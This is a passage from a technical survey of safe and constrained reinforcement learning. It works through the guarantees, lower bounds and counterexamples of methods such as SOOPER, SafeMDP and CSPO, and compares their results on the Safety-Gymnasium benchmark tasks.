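Without discounting, the equation has many solutions. For example, if h never exceeds 1, F = 10 everywhere is a solution. Discounting leaves only one solution but changes its meaning, because a comfortable margin now can outweigh a violation later. Suppose h is −1 until an unavoidable violation and 0.5 from then on. With γ = 0.99, F is negative 41 steps before the violation, so a learner that relies on its sign would treat that state as safe. The function G in safe equilibrium exploration avoids this problem because it is never negative, so safety at one step cannot cancel danger at another.

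*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to random dynamics with an algorithm called RESPO. For each state, RESPO estimates the probability that the policy will lead to a violation. In states from which some policy can avoid violations, it maximises reward while keeping the system safe. In other states, it minimises discounted violations and tries to bring the system back to a state from which it can stay safe.

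The safe set actor-critic, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses a safety index φ instead. The constraint is

φ(x′) ≤ max( φ(x) − η, 0 )

with η > 0. An action that raises φ above zero incurs a penalty before any collision occurs, which matters because a learner that receives penalties only for collisions stops receiving them once it becomes safe.

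The convergence proofs concern the end of training and don't limit violations by the policies that the learner tries along the way. In reachability-constrained reinforcement learning and RESPO, the value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. With suitable shrinking step sizes, the parameters converge to a local optimum with probability one. The safe set actor-critic is proven to converge to a constrained optimum under its own assumptions.

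The tutorial by Yang and colleagues explains why a policy can be unsafe during training even if it is safe at convergence. A partly trained policy has no guaranteed minimum safe region and may be unsafe from almost every state. A minimum is guaranteed once the policy satisfies the training constraint in every state where this is possible. In their emergency-braking example, the policy drove a vehicle from a permitted state into a forbidden one after 50 training steps, but kept it safe after 10,000.

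### A safe policy to fall back on

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, protects the system during training with a cautious backup policy. This prior policy might come from a simulator or old data. The constraint is a budget d on expected discounted cost, as in a CMDP, but SOOPER enforces it with a filter.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the learner took the action and then switched to the prior policy:

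(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

If the inequality holds, the system takes the learner's action; otherwise, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode. The test thus defines a safe set, made up of the combinations of state and budget already used from which the prior policy can finish within budget.

SOOPER makes Q pessimistic by adding a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every step. The theorem requires a penalty weight of 5,940 with four state variables, γ = 0.99, costs between 0 and 1, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and a model kernel (its measure of similarity between inputs) of at most 1. To fit within a budget of 25, the model's uncertainty would then have to average less than about 0.00004 per step. Wendl and colleagues treated the weight as an adjustable setting in their tests.

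The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, a calibrated model and a prior policy that meets the budget under every initially plausible model. The proof is simple when the dynamics are deterministic. The learner takes an action only if it could then switch to the prior policy and still finish within budget. If the next action fails this test, the learner switches to the prior policy, which the previous test showed would keep it within budget.

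Random dynamics create a gap in the proof. Suppose the budget is 1 and there is no discounting. The learner's action costs nothing but leads with equal probability to a good state, where the prior policy would cost 0, or to a bad state, where it would cost 1.8. The average is 0.9, so the action passes. In the bad state the prior policy takes over and the total is 1.8. In the good state the learner can take another action that costs 0.9, because that also passes the test. The expected total is then

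½ × 1.8 + ½ × 0.9 = 1.35

which is over the budget even though every estimate was exact. The proof bounds the average cost of switching over all outcomes of a random step, but the learner switches only after the bad ones and spends the savings from the good ones. The excess cannot be greater than the largest increase that a single random transition or starting state can cause in the prior policy's expected cost, so it is small when the noise has little effect. A test that allowed for the worst outcome of each transition would close the gap, at the price of more caution.

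To learn to outperform its prior policy, SOOPER trains in its own model of the environment, where an episode ends whenever the test would fail. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned, which discourages triggering the switch unless the prior policy is the better option. A bonus for uncertain states encourages the learner to collect data that will make the test less restrictive.

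Over N episodes, the regret bound is of order Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much information the data can provide about the dynamics. The bound guarantees that average regret per episode vanishes only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for every model that meets the assumptions. The analysis also assumes that the best policy's cost is strictly below the budget. This assumption fails in a finite CMDP whenever the budget binds, by Fan and colleagues' boundary theorem.

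Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. It stayed within the budget on all five and earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. It also remained safe when they added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, and in a task where the learner saw only camera images. When they removed the early endings from training, the learner kept triggering the prior policy and incurring high costs.

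SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled car that had to steer around three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five runs, its reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget. In these tests, uncertainty was estimated from the disagreement among a set of neural networks, which does not ensure the calibration that the theorem requires. The constraint limited total cost, so it did not rule out touching a tyre.

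### From a cost budget to a safe state set

A sufficiently small budget can, however, limit the probability of ever entering a forbidden state within a given time. Let S be the set of permitted states, and charge a cost of 1 for every step outside it. The expected discounted cost is then the expected discounted time outside S:

C = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(xₜ not in S) ]

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the system first leaves S at some step τ ≤ T, that step alone contributes γ^τ, which is at least γᵀ. Therefore

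C ≥ γᵀ · Pr(the system leaves S within T steps)

and a budget of C ≤ γᵀ δ ensures that the probability of leaving within T steps is at most δ. A CMDP method that guarantees this budget for every policy it runs also guarantees this level of state safety during training.

The budget can be extremely small. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, γᵀ is about 0.00004, so limiting the probability to 1 per cent requires a budget of about 0.0000004. Discounted cost can reach 100, so estimating it to that accuracy with 99 per cent confidence would take about 10¹⁷ episodes under Hoeffding's inequality. Counting exits directly takes far fewer episodes, since 459 independent episodes without an exit are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the probability is below 1 per cent.

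Most of the difficulty comes from discounting. The factor rises to 0.37 with γ = 0.999. It is 1 for fixed-length episodes without discounting, so a budget of 0.01 on the expected number of steps outside S is enough. If the system can never return after leaving, the discounted budget can be multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

Even the tiny budget gives no guarantee after step T. A system that always leaves S at step 2,000 and never returns has a discounted cost of only about 0.0000002 when γ = 0.99, so it meets the budget for T = 1,000 even though it is certain to fail. A barrier or reachability certificate has no such time limit, but it requires a valid model of the dynamics, which a CMDP method does not need.

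## Lower bounds and counterexamples on the assumptions

An assumption used in a proof may not be necessary, because a better proof might not need it. A lower bound can show that the assumption is necessary by limiting what any algorithm could achieve without it, and a counterexample can do so by giving a problem on which a method fails without it.

### A safe policy to start from

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, A and B, in every episode. One costs 1 and the other costs 0, but the learner does not know which is which, and the budget is 0.4. If its first policy picks A with probability q, the expected cost is q if A is the costly action and 1 − q if B is. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The first policy therefore exceeds the budget by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases, whatever q is.

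Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation from the first episode in both cases. Knowing the rewards, the transitions and the Slater gap would not help, since the gap is 0.4 in both. The problem gets worse with more actions. If only one of ten actions has zero cost, the first policy must give some action a probability of 0.1 or less, and if that is the zero-cost action, the expected cost is at least 0.9.

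Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the learner starts somewhere safe. The zero-violation algorithms OptPess-LP and DOPE+ meet this condition with a known safe policy. Old data or a trustworthy simulator could also supply the missing information. A learner with none of these can still limit its total violation. In the two-action problem, it can start with q = 0.5 and learn from one episode which action is costly, so its strong violation is 0.1 however long training lasts.

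### The Slater gap

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, asked how much harder a problem becomes when the final policy may not exceed the budget at all. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It must find a policy whose reward is within ε of the constrained optimum. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, and under strict feasibility it may not exceed it. For S states, A actions and a Slater gap ξ, the numbers of samples needed are of order

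SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)  (relaxed)  and  SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ξ² ε²)  (strict)

ignoring logarithms. The relaxed rate is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The table evaluates both rates for 20 states, five actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, with all constants set to 1.

| Slater gap ξ | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the largest possible) | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
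| 1 | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

Vaswani and colleagues use a choice between two actions to show why the same small estimation error loses far more reward when the gap is small. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 0.4 + ξ, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.4 − ξ, and the budget is 0.4. The best policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5. If ξ = 0.1, a learner that overestimates the cost of the safe action by 0.01 takes that action 52.6 per cent of the time and earns 0.474. If ξ = 0.01, the same error makes the safe action appear to cost exactly 0.4, so the learner never takes the risky one and earns nothing.

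The strict rate follows from the same effect. To rule out violations, the learner needs a safety margin at least as large as its estimation error. Each unit of margin can reduce reward by about 1/((1 − γ)ξ), so to keep the loss within ε, the margin can be at most about ε(1 − γ)ξ. With N samples per state–action pair, the estimated cost has an error of about 1/√((1 − γ)³N). Setting this equal to the margin gives N = 1/((1 − γ)⁵ξ²ε²).

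Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. They construct SA + 1 problems that differ only in how likely one action is to keep the process in a rewarding state. These differences change expected reward and cost only by order ε(1 − γ)ξ, but the constraint amplifies their effect on the best attainable reward, so a policy that is good enough for one problem is not good enough for another. To succeed on all of the problems, a learner must sample every state–action pair often enough to detect these differences. Particular problems may be much easier. The bound also applies only to the number of samples and does not limit what happens while the learner collects them, though the lack of a limit is harmless in a simulator.

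Later work has extended these results:

- *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the simulator. For episodes of H steps, the rates are SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility. The lower bound still applies, because a simulator could imitate any learner that runs episodes.
- *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages. Its upper bound for strict feasibility also grows as 1/(ε²ξ²).
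- *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that the gap is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it will do, at the price of more samples.

With a simulator, the learner can estimate the gap ξ, which is the spare budget of the safest policy. In the procedure of Vaswani and colleagues, the learner refines its estimate until the estimate is at least nine times the possible error. This gives ξ to within 20 per cent and takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ξ²) samples per state-action pair. If ξ is zero, the procedure never stops.

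### A limit on how fast cost can change

Suppose a policy consists of one number θ, such as the voltage of a motor, and the budget is 0.4. The learner has tried several settings, and each cost 0.3. It now considers a new setting θ′. Two possible cost functions are

C₁(θ) = 0.3  and  C₂(θ) = 0.3 + 0.7 max(0, 1 − |θ − θ′| / r)

If r is smaller than the distance from θ′ to the nearest tried setting, the two functions have the same values and gradients at every setting the learner has tried. But C₂(θ′) = 1, far above the budget. The learner can never tell the functions apart by repeating old settings, so it must either stay with those settings or risk a violation.

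A limit on the slope removes the dilemma. If cost changes by at most 2 per unit of θ, every setting within 0.05 of a tried one costs at most 0.4. But if the learner assumes a limit of 2 and the true limit is 14, a setting 0.05 away could cost 1. If it assumes 200, it can move only 0.0005 at a time, and a possible error of 0.1 in the measured cost would prevent it from moving at all. A rounded version of the bump shows the same problem for the smoothness constant.

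Research on safe Bayesian optimisation, in which a learner tunes a system without trying unsafe settings, shows what can happen when an assumed bound is wrong. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, models the unknown function with a Gaussian process. Its safety proof needs an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which measures how sharply the function varies relative to the model. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a bound that is too low can easily lead to safety violations, and one that is far too high can leave the algorithm stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) says engineers currently have no way to derive a valid bound from what they typically know about a system. It describes an alternative, LoSBO, that relies instead on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement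 noise.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It presents an algorithm that estimates the norm from data and gives a safety proof for it. The bump example shows that such a proof must replace the known norm with some other assumption about the function, because data from the tried settings cannot rule out C₂ if r is small enough.

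### A way back

A learner can also get stuck in a safe place. Suppose a rover explores four areas, and the table lists the moves it can make without damage.

| Area | Safe moves |
|---|---|
| Base | stay, or go to the ridge |
| Ridge | go to the base, the plateau or the crater |
| Plateau | stay, or go to the ridge |
| Crater | stay |

The rover can sit in the crater forever without harm, so the crater belongs to the set of safe states, and a barrier function for that set would not keep the rover out. But if the rover enters the crater before seeing the plateau, it will never see the plateau.

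Turchetta and colleagues prevent this with three requirements. A learner may add a state to its explored set S only if

1. the data show that the state is safe,
2. the learner can reach it in one step from S, and
3. the learner can return from it to S through states that the data show to be safe.

Starting from the base, the rover adds the ridge and then the plateau, but never the crater. The route back can take several steps and include states the rover has not visited, if its model already certifies them.

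Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each action leads but not which states are safe. It measures a safety score, such as the slope of the ground, and uses a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant to predict the score nearby. Among the states that might enlarge the safe set, it then goes to the one whose score is most uncertain. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, finds the whole region that meets the three requirements, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, a known bound on the RKHS norm and a safe starting set whose states are all reachable from one another.

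In one test, SafeMDP guided a simulated rover over a model of Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety requirement, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action.

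The test used narrower error bars than the theorem requires. For δ = 0.01, the theorem's would have been at least 400 times as wide at the end of the run. Turchetta and colleagues chose the narrower ones to provide safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run.

### Fixed prices

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that giving each constraint a fixed weight may not produce the required behaviour. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible in region 0. From region 0 it must move to region 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each region.

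Replacing the constraints with rewards gives the robot 1 per step in region 0, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the robot spends half its time in region 0, which leaves too little for the other two. If the larger of the two is above 1, the robot stays forever in a region with that reward. If one is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the robot has no reason to visit the region with the lower reward. If both are 1, every policy earns the same total, so maximizing reward doesn't distinguish the best policy under the constraints from any other.

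Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties should be common. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. With the correct Lagrange multipliers, both kinds of policy must then maximize the Lagrangian.

Entropy regularisation resolves this example. When both Lagrange multipliers are 1, even a tiny bonus for randomness makes the equal-probability policy the only optimal one. However, the multipliers must be very accurate, as in the two-action example.

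Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the robot learns a good policy for every combination of multiplier values. The multipliers keep changing after deployment, so each one reflects how far the robot has fallen behind on a requirement. With a step size of 0.5, a period spent entirely in region 1 lowers λ₁ by 0.33 and raises λ₂ by 0.17. Eventually λ₂ exceeds λ₁, and the robot leaves region 1.

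They prove that the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability one and that the reward differs from the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes a positive Slater gap and an exactly optimal policy for each set of Lagrange multipliers. It does not guarantee that each policy is feasible. In their run of the example, the robot switched between policies that each violated the constraints, and only the average over all periods reached one third. A guarantee on the average is enough for monitoring, where a late visit can make up for a missed one, but not for avoiding collisions.

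### Limits that must hold in every episode

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study limits that must hold with probability one rather than on average. Each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total must not exceed Δ.

A policy that looks only at the current state cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose "left" earns 1, causes one unit of damage and returns to the same state, while "right" ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed Δ, the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory that goes left with any positive probability will sometimes do so more than Δ times, so the only safe one always goes right.

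If an expected-cost constraint instead limits damage to 5 on average, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6. It earns 5 on average, the same as the plan with memory, but causes more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes.

Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining damage allowance to the state. For each state and action, they calculate the smallest allowance k that makes the action safe:

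k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of ( damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) )

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. In the example, k is 1 for left and 0 for right, so the learner may go left while it has at least one unit left.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also stores a running total in the state, but for constraints on long-run averages. It contrasts its bounded penalty for violations with the infinite penalty that Sootla and colleagues (2022) used to enforce a limit in every episode. The bounded penalty makes it possible to prove upper bounds on regret and total violation.

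The formula for k depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, Castellano and colleagues show that

(1/μ) log(2S²A/δ)

samples of each state–action pair reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 states, five actions and μ = δ = 0.01, this is about 1,290 samples per pair, or 129,000 in total. The number does not depend on γ or on a Slater gap, even though the gap is zero when no damage is allowed.

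These samples come from a simulator and include every dangerous action. A learner in the real world would suffer damage from those actions. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), by the same four researchers, treats the case Δ = 0. Its algorithm identifies unsafe state–action pairs in a finite expected number of steps, with a trade-off between detection speed and the damage encountered.

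The number of damaging episodes is bounded if each episode ends at the first damage, a safe policy exists, and the learner never chooses an action it has marked as unsafe when it has an alternative. The learner marks an action as unsafe in a particular state after seeing it cause damage there or lead to a state where every action is unsafe. Every damaging episode then reveals at least one new unsafe state-action pair, so a problem with 20 states and five actions can have at most 100 such episodes.

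The learner cannot tell when the last of them has passed unless it knows μ. An action that causes damage once in 10,000 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of causing no damage in 1,290 attempts.

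## Experiments in simulation and on physical machines

In practice, researchers train constrained learners with neural networks, small batches of episodes and constants chosen by trial and error. These learners rarely meet the conditions of the proofs that guarantee safety, so experiments are needed to measure how often they exceed their safety limits.

### The standard tests

Most experiments use one of two collections of simulated robot tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei released the older one, Safety Gym, at OpenAI in 2019. In its tasks, a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Ji and colleagues released the successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. It has similar navigation tasks and adds locomotion tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for running forward but must obey a speed limit.

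The simulator typically assigns a cost of 1 to each time step in which the robot is inside a hazard or above the speed limit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the usual limit on its total cost is 25, so the robot is allowed to be unsafe for 2.5 per cent of the time on average.

The proofs mostly bound discounted cost, whereas these tests measure the plain sum of costs over an episode. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a policy that is unsafe in every fourth step of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 25 but a total cost of 250.

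### Why the final cost is not enough

Papers usually report the average return and cost at the end of training, which doesn't show whether a learner that became safe stayed safe. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon trained 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each of 500 epochs. For six of the methods, they also counted the epochs in which the average cost exceeded the budget of 25, and how many epochs it took to get back within budget each time.

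The table gives their results for PointGoal, in which a simple robot must reach a series of goals. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty, and FOCOPS is a first-order method related to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The last column is the number of epochs over budget divided by the average recovery time, so it is only a rough estimate.

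| Method | Final return | Final cost | Epochs over budget | Epochs per recovery | Separate violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-sensitive method (CSPO) | 23.8 | 23.7 | 66 | 3.1 | 21 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 23.1 | 24.3 | 116 | 4.1 | 28 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 | 22.0 | 112 | 7.1 | 16 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.4 | 25.1 | 144 | 6.5 | 22 |
| FOCOPS | 15.6 | 30.8 | 215 | 21.5 | 10 |

PPO-Lagrangian finished with the lowest cost, but it exceeded the cost limit in 112 epochs. If that count excludes the first 30 per cent of training, as the paper's measure of violation frequency does, this is almost a third of the remaining epochs.

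CSPO recovered from violations more than twice as fast as PPO-Lagrangian, so its violations were shorter, but it seems to have crossed the boundary more often, about 21 times compared with 16. By the same estimate, CSPO had more separate violations on all nine tasks.

Some of the crossings may be sampling noise. An epoch has 20,000 steps, or only 20 full episodes. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 10, a fixed policy with a true cost of 23.7 will appear to exceed the budget in about 28 per cent of epochs.

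A count of epochs over the limit also ignores how far the cost exceeds it, so an average cost of 26 counts as much as an average of 100. The worst violation matters most when one bad policy could wreck a machine. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some episodes under FOCOPS had costs above 100 in two tasks where a robot drives in circles.

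Averages over runs can also hide a failure. If four runs end with a cost of 15 and one ends with 60, the mean is 24, which is within the budget. The final costs in the table are interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the data. In this example the interquartile mean is 15, because the run that ended with 60 is discarded.

### How the main methods compare

PointGoal also appears in the study by Sun and colleagues and in the older *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024). The table lists return first and cost second, and the budget is 25 throughout.

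| Method | *CSPO* | Sun and colleagues | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 22.6 / 26.9 | 20.0 / 26.5 | 24 / 36 |
| Log barrier (IPO) | 23.4 / 27.5 | – | 22 / 37 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 / 22.0 | – | 15 / 20 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.4 / 25.1 | 9.4 / 28.6 | 8.4 / 34 |
| The paper's own method | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.3 / 29.8 | 12 / 27 |

CPO and the log-barrier method earned high returns but finished over the safety budget in every study that tested them. PPO-Lagrangian earned less but stayed within the budget. The PID method earned far less than the other three and still exceeded the budget, though by only 0.1 in one study.

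The order is similar across the nine tasks of Belouadah and colleagues. C-TRPO, whose trust region contains a barrier, finished within the budget on six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method on five each, and the log barrier on one. *GUARD* (2023), an earlier benchmark, also ranked Lagrangian methods first for safety and CPO-based methods next. The CPO-based methods kept returns close to those of unconstrained learning but became less safe on robots with many joints. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward with robot arms.

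The poor results for PID control are surprising, because Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reported that it had the best performance on Safety Gym at the time. Sun and colleagues blame the controller's gains, which can over-correct when the policy is a neural network. PID control did better at running. On the Ant task in *CSPO*, it earned a reward of 3,190 with a cost of 25.3, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,134.

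Some comparisons carry little information. In Dey and colleagues' humanoid task, all nine methods had a cost of zero, so the task did not test the constraint. Sun and colleagues report identical returns, costs and error bars for CPO and a penalty method on the CarCircle task, which is probably a copying error.

These tests provide little evidence about the theorems. In *CSPO*, CPO ran with γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01. With these settings, CPO's proof allowed an excess of 140 in the earlier numerical example, so an overshoot of 2 on PointGoal is consistent with the proof, although the proof did not imply that the overshoot would be so small. The log barrier's theorem does not cover the intermediate policies during training.

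### Sensitivity to the multiplier

A designer who fixes the multiplier in advance has to guess the right value for each task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on a network that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its recent episodes, with no change to its weights. The experimenters looked for the largest multiplier that kept the return above 75 per cent of its value without a penalty. It was 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The multiplier chosen for PointGoal would probably ruin the return in DarkRoom.

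A multiplier that adjusts itself avoids this guess but needs a starting value and a learning rate. Belouadah and colleagues varied both. PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when the multiplier started large, and it could stay over budget for a long time or oscillate when the multiplier started small. CSPO was less sensitive, though a starting value of 0.1 left it well below the budget, with lower returns.

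*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also found that the learning rate strongly affects Lagrangian methods. The effect was worst in a method that uses a second network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. The study's main experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, while PPO-Lagrangian in *CSPO* used 0.035. The algorithms differ, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the 3,500-fold difference suggests that a rate reported in one study gives designers little guidance for another.

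The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume exact values, shrinking step sizes, regularisation or optimistic updates. None of them covers PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a fixed learning rate and sampled costs.

### Corrections that start after a violation

Belouadah and colleagues blame oscillation on two things. The multiplier reacts late, and standard methods apply the same correction however steeply the cost changes with the parameters. Where the cost is steep, the correction overshoots, and where it is flat, recovery takes too long. CSPO therefore replaces the multiplier λ with

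λ + α max(0, V) / ‖∇V‖²

where V is the constraint residual and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The added term comes from the shortest step to the boundary if cost were linear in the parameters.

In the two-action example, with p as the parameter, the slope of the cost is 1. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the correction adds 0.085 to the multiplier. The correction works like the proportional term of a PID controller, except that it switches off inside the feasible set. It damps the swings, but it has no effect on a learner approaching the boundary from inside until the learner has crossed.

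The recovery guarantee does not cover any policy in the same example. It says that a small enough step reduces the violation, but only when the violation exceeds about G/α, where G is the largest reward slope times the largest cost slope. Here G is 1, so the threshold is about 1.18, and no policy can exceed the budget by more than 0.6.

According to a separate theorem, the method reaches an approximate KKT point after on the order of ε⁻⁶ updates. The theorem's conditions for such a point require λ max(0, C − d) to be small, not λ(C − d), so p = 0.1 with λ = 1 also satisfies them, though it is far from the optimum at 0.4. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small policy steps, whereas the tested algorithm used sampled advantages, clipped PPO updates and a smoothed estimate of the slope.

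CSPO finished within the budget on all nine test tasks. It recovered fastest of the six methods on six tasks, and the augmented Lagrangian was faster on the other three. As the design intends, recovery took longer where the cost was steep, at 6.2 epochs against 2.3 on the humanoid task. CSPO's caution can reduce its reward. On HalfCheetah it earned a reward of 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 and also stayed within the budget.

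Sun and colleagues identify a different problem with trust-region methods. If the current policy far exceeds the safety limit, the trust region may contain no feasible policy, in which case the update has no solution. Their method, feasible constraint policy optimisation (FCPO), replaces the hard constraint with a penalty of σ times the predicted violation, so every update has a solution. To limit the fluctuations of ordinary multipliers, FCPO uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits the problem into simpler updates and cycles through the policy, the predicted violation and the multiplier.

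Sun and colleagues prove that a feasible policy stays feasible if σ is large enough, each update is solved exactly, and a worst-case error term is added to the predicted cost. That term forces tiny steps, as it does in CPO's stricter update, so they replace it with a trust region. The policy can then exceed the limit by up to CPO's overshoot bound plus any violation that the update itself predicts. The version they tested departs further from the theorem because it uses clipped PPO updates.

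FCPO met the budget on six of eight tasks. On one of them, Swimmer, it earned 147, while no other method exceeded 45. It went over the budget on the other two, PointGoal and CarGoal, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. The penalty weight σ does not seem to be the reason, because the cost on PointGoal stayed between 27 and 34 as σ went from 5 to 40.

Sun and colleagues trained each model with one random seed and tested it with ten others, so the error bars show variation between tests of a trained policy, not between training runs. Their learning curves do cover five runs. In the tests, the policies always took the most probable action, which in the two-action example would turn p = 0.4 into 0 and p = 0.6 into 1. On PointCircle, this raised the return from about 47 during training to 96 in the test, so the cost in the test may also differ from the cost of the policies run during training.

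### Penalties that start before the boundary

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, argue that Lagrangian methods oscillate because they respond only to violations that have already happened. They return to the log barrier but extend it past the boundary, where the logarithm is undefined. Their penalty is

−(1/τ) log(−V)  if V ≤ −1/τ²

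and continues beyond that point as a straight line of slope τ. A policy that crosses the boundary therefore still has a gradient to bring it back.

In the two-action example with τ = 10, the learner settles at p = 0.3, and the straight part of the penalty begins at p = 0.39. With τ = 100, the learner settles at p = 0.39. The penalty fails if τ is smaller than the correct multiplier. At τ = 0.5, the penalty's slope is 0.5 everywhere in the example, which is less than the reward's slope, so p rises to 1. Even a large τ gives only a finite penalty, and a long step can still cross the boundary.

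To steer exploration near the boundary, the method adds a small bonus there for actions that strongly affect the cost. Its theorems bound the loss from the barrier and the change in the objective after each update. The second bound has only negative terms, so it limits how much an update can harm the objective but does not guarantee an improvement.

Yang and colleagues also state that, from any initial policy, their method's total violation is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by a positive amount that grows without limit. This cannot hold for every CMDP. In the two-action example with a budget of 1, no policy can violate the constraint, so both totals are zero.

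The experiments are more persuasive. They cover four running tasks with six runs each, and each budget is half the cost of an unconstrained learner. The resulting budgets, from 250 to 465, are much looser than the usual 25, so the results cannot be added to the earlier rankings. The proactive method and a method with an adaptive penalty both finished within the budget on all four tasks, but the adaptive-penalty method earned 17 to 28 per cent less reward.

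On HalfCheetah, the 95 per cent interval for the proactive method's cost was 432 ± 16, against 515 ± 294 for a Lagrangian trust-region method. The proactive method's narrow spread between runs is good evidence of stability. The published averages do not count the violations during training, although the learning curves show smaller swings.

Dey and colleagues trace oscillation to penalties that start abruptly at the boundary, and they add that a large fixed penalty magnifies errors in the estimates. Their permeable barrier lets some of the penalty leak into the feasible side:

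(1/β) log(1 + e^(βV))

For large β this is almost zero below the budget and almost V above it. A smaller β spreads the transition over a wider range. A weight on the penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, as a multiplier does.

At the boundary the slope of this curve is half its maximum, so in the two-action example reward and penalty balance at p = 0.4 when the weight is 2, twice the correct multiplier. Near that point the pull back towards safety strengthens as p rises and weakens as p falls. This damps swings on both sides, whereas CSPO's correction damps them only above the budget.

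The theorem shows that the best value of the penalised objective exceeds that of the original problem by at most log(2)/β per constraint, or about 0.07 for β = 10. It does not account for the changing weight or bound the cost. If the risky action had a reward of 2, the unweighted penalty would never be steep enough to outweigh it. The bound would still hold, but the best policy for the penalised objective would be p = 1.

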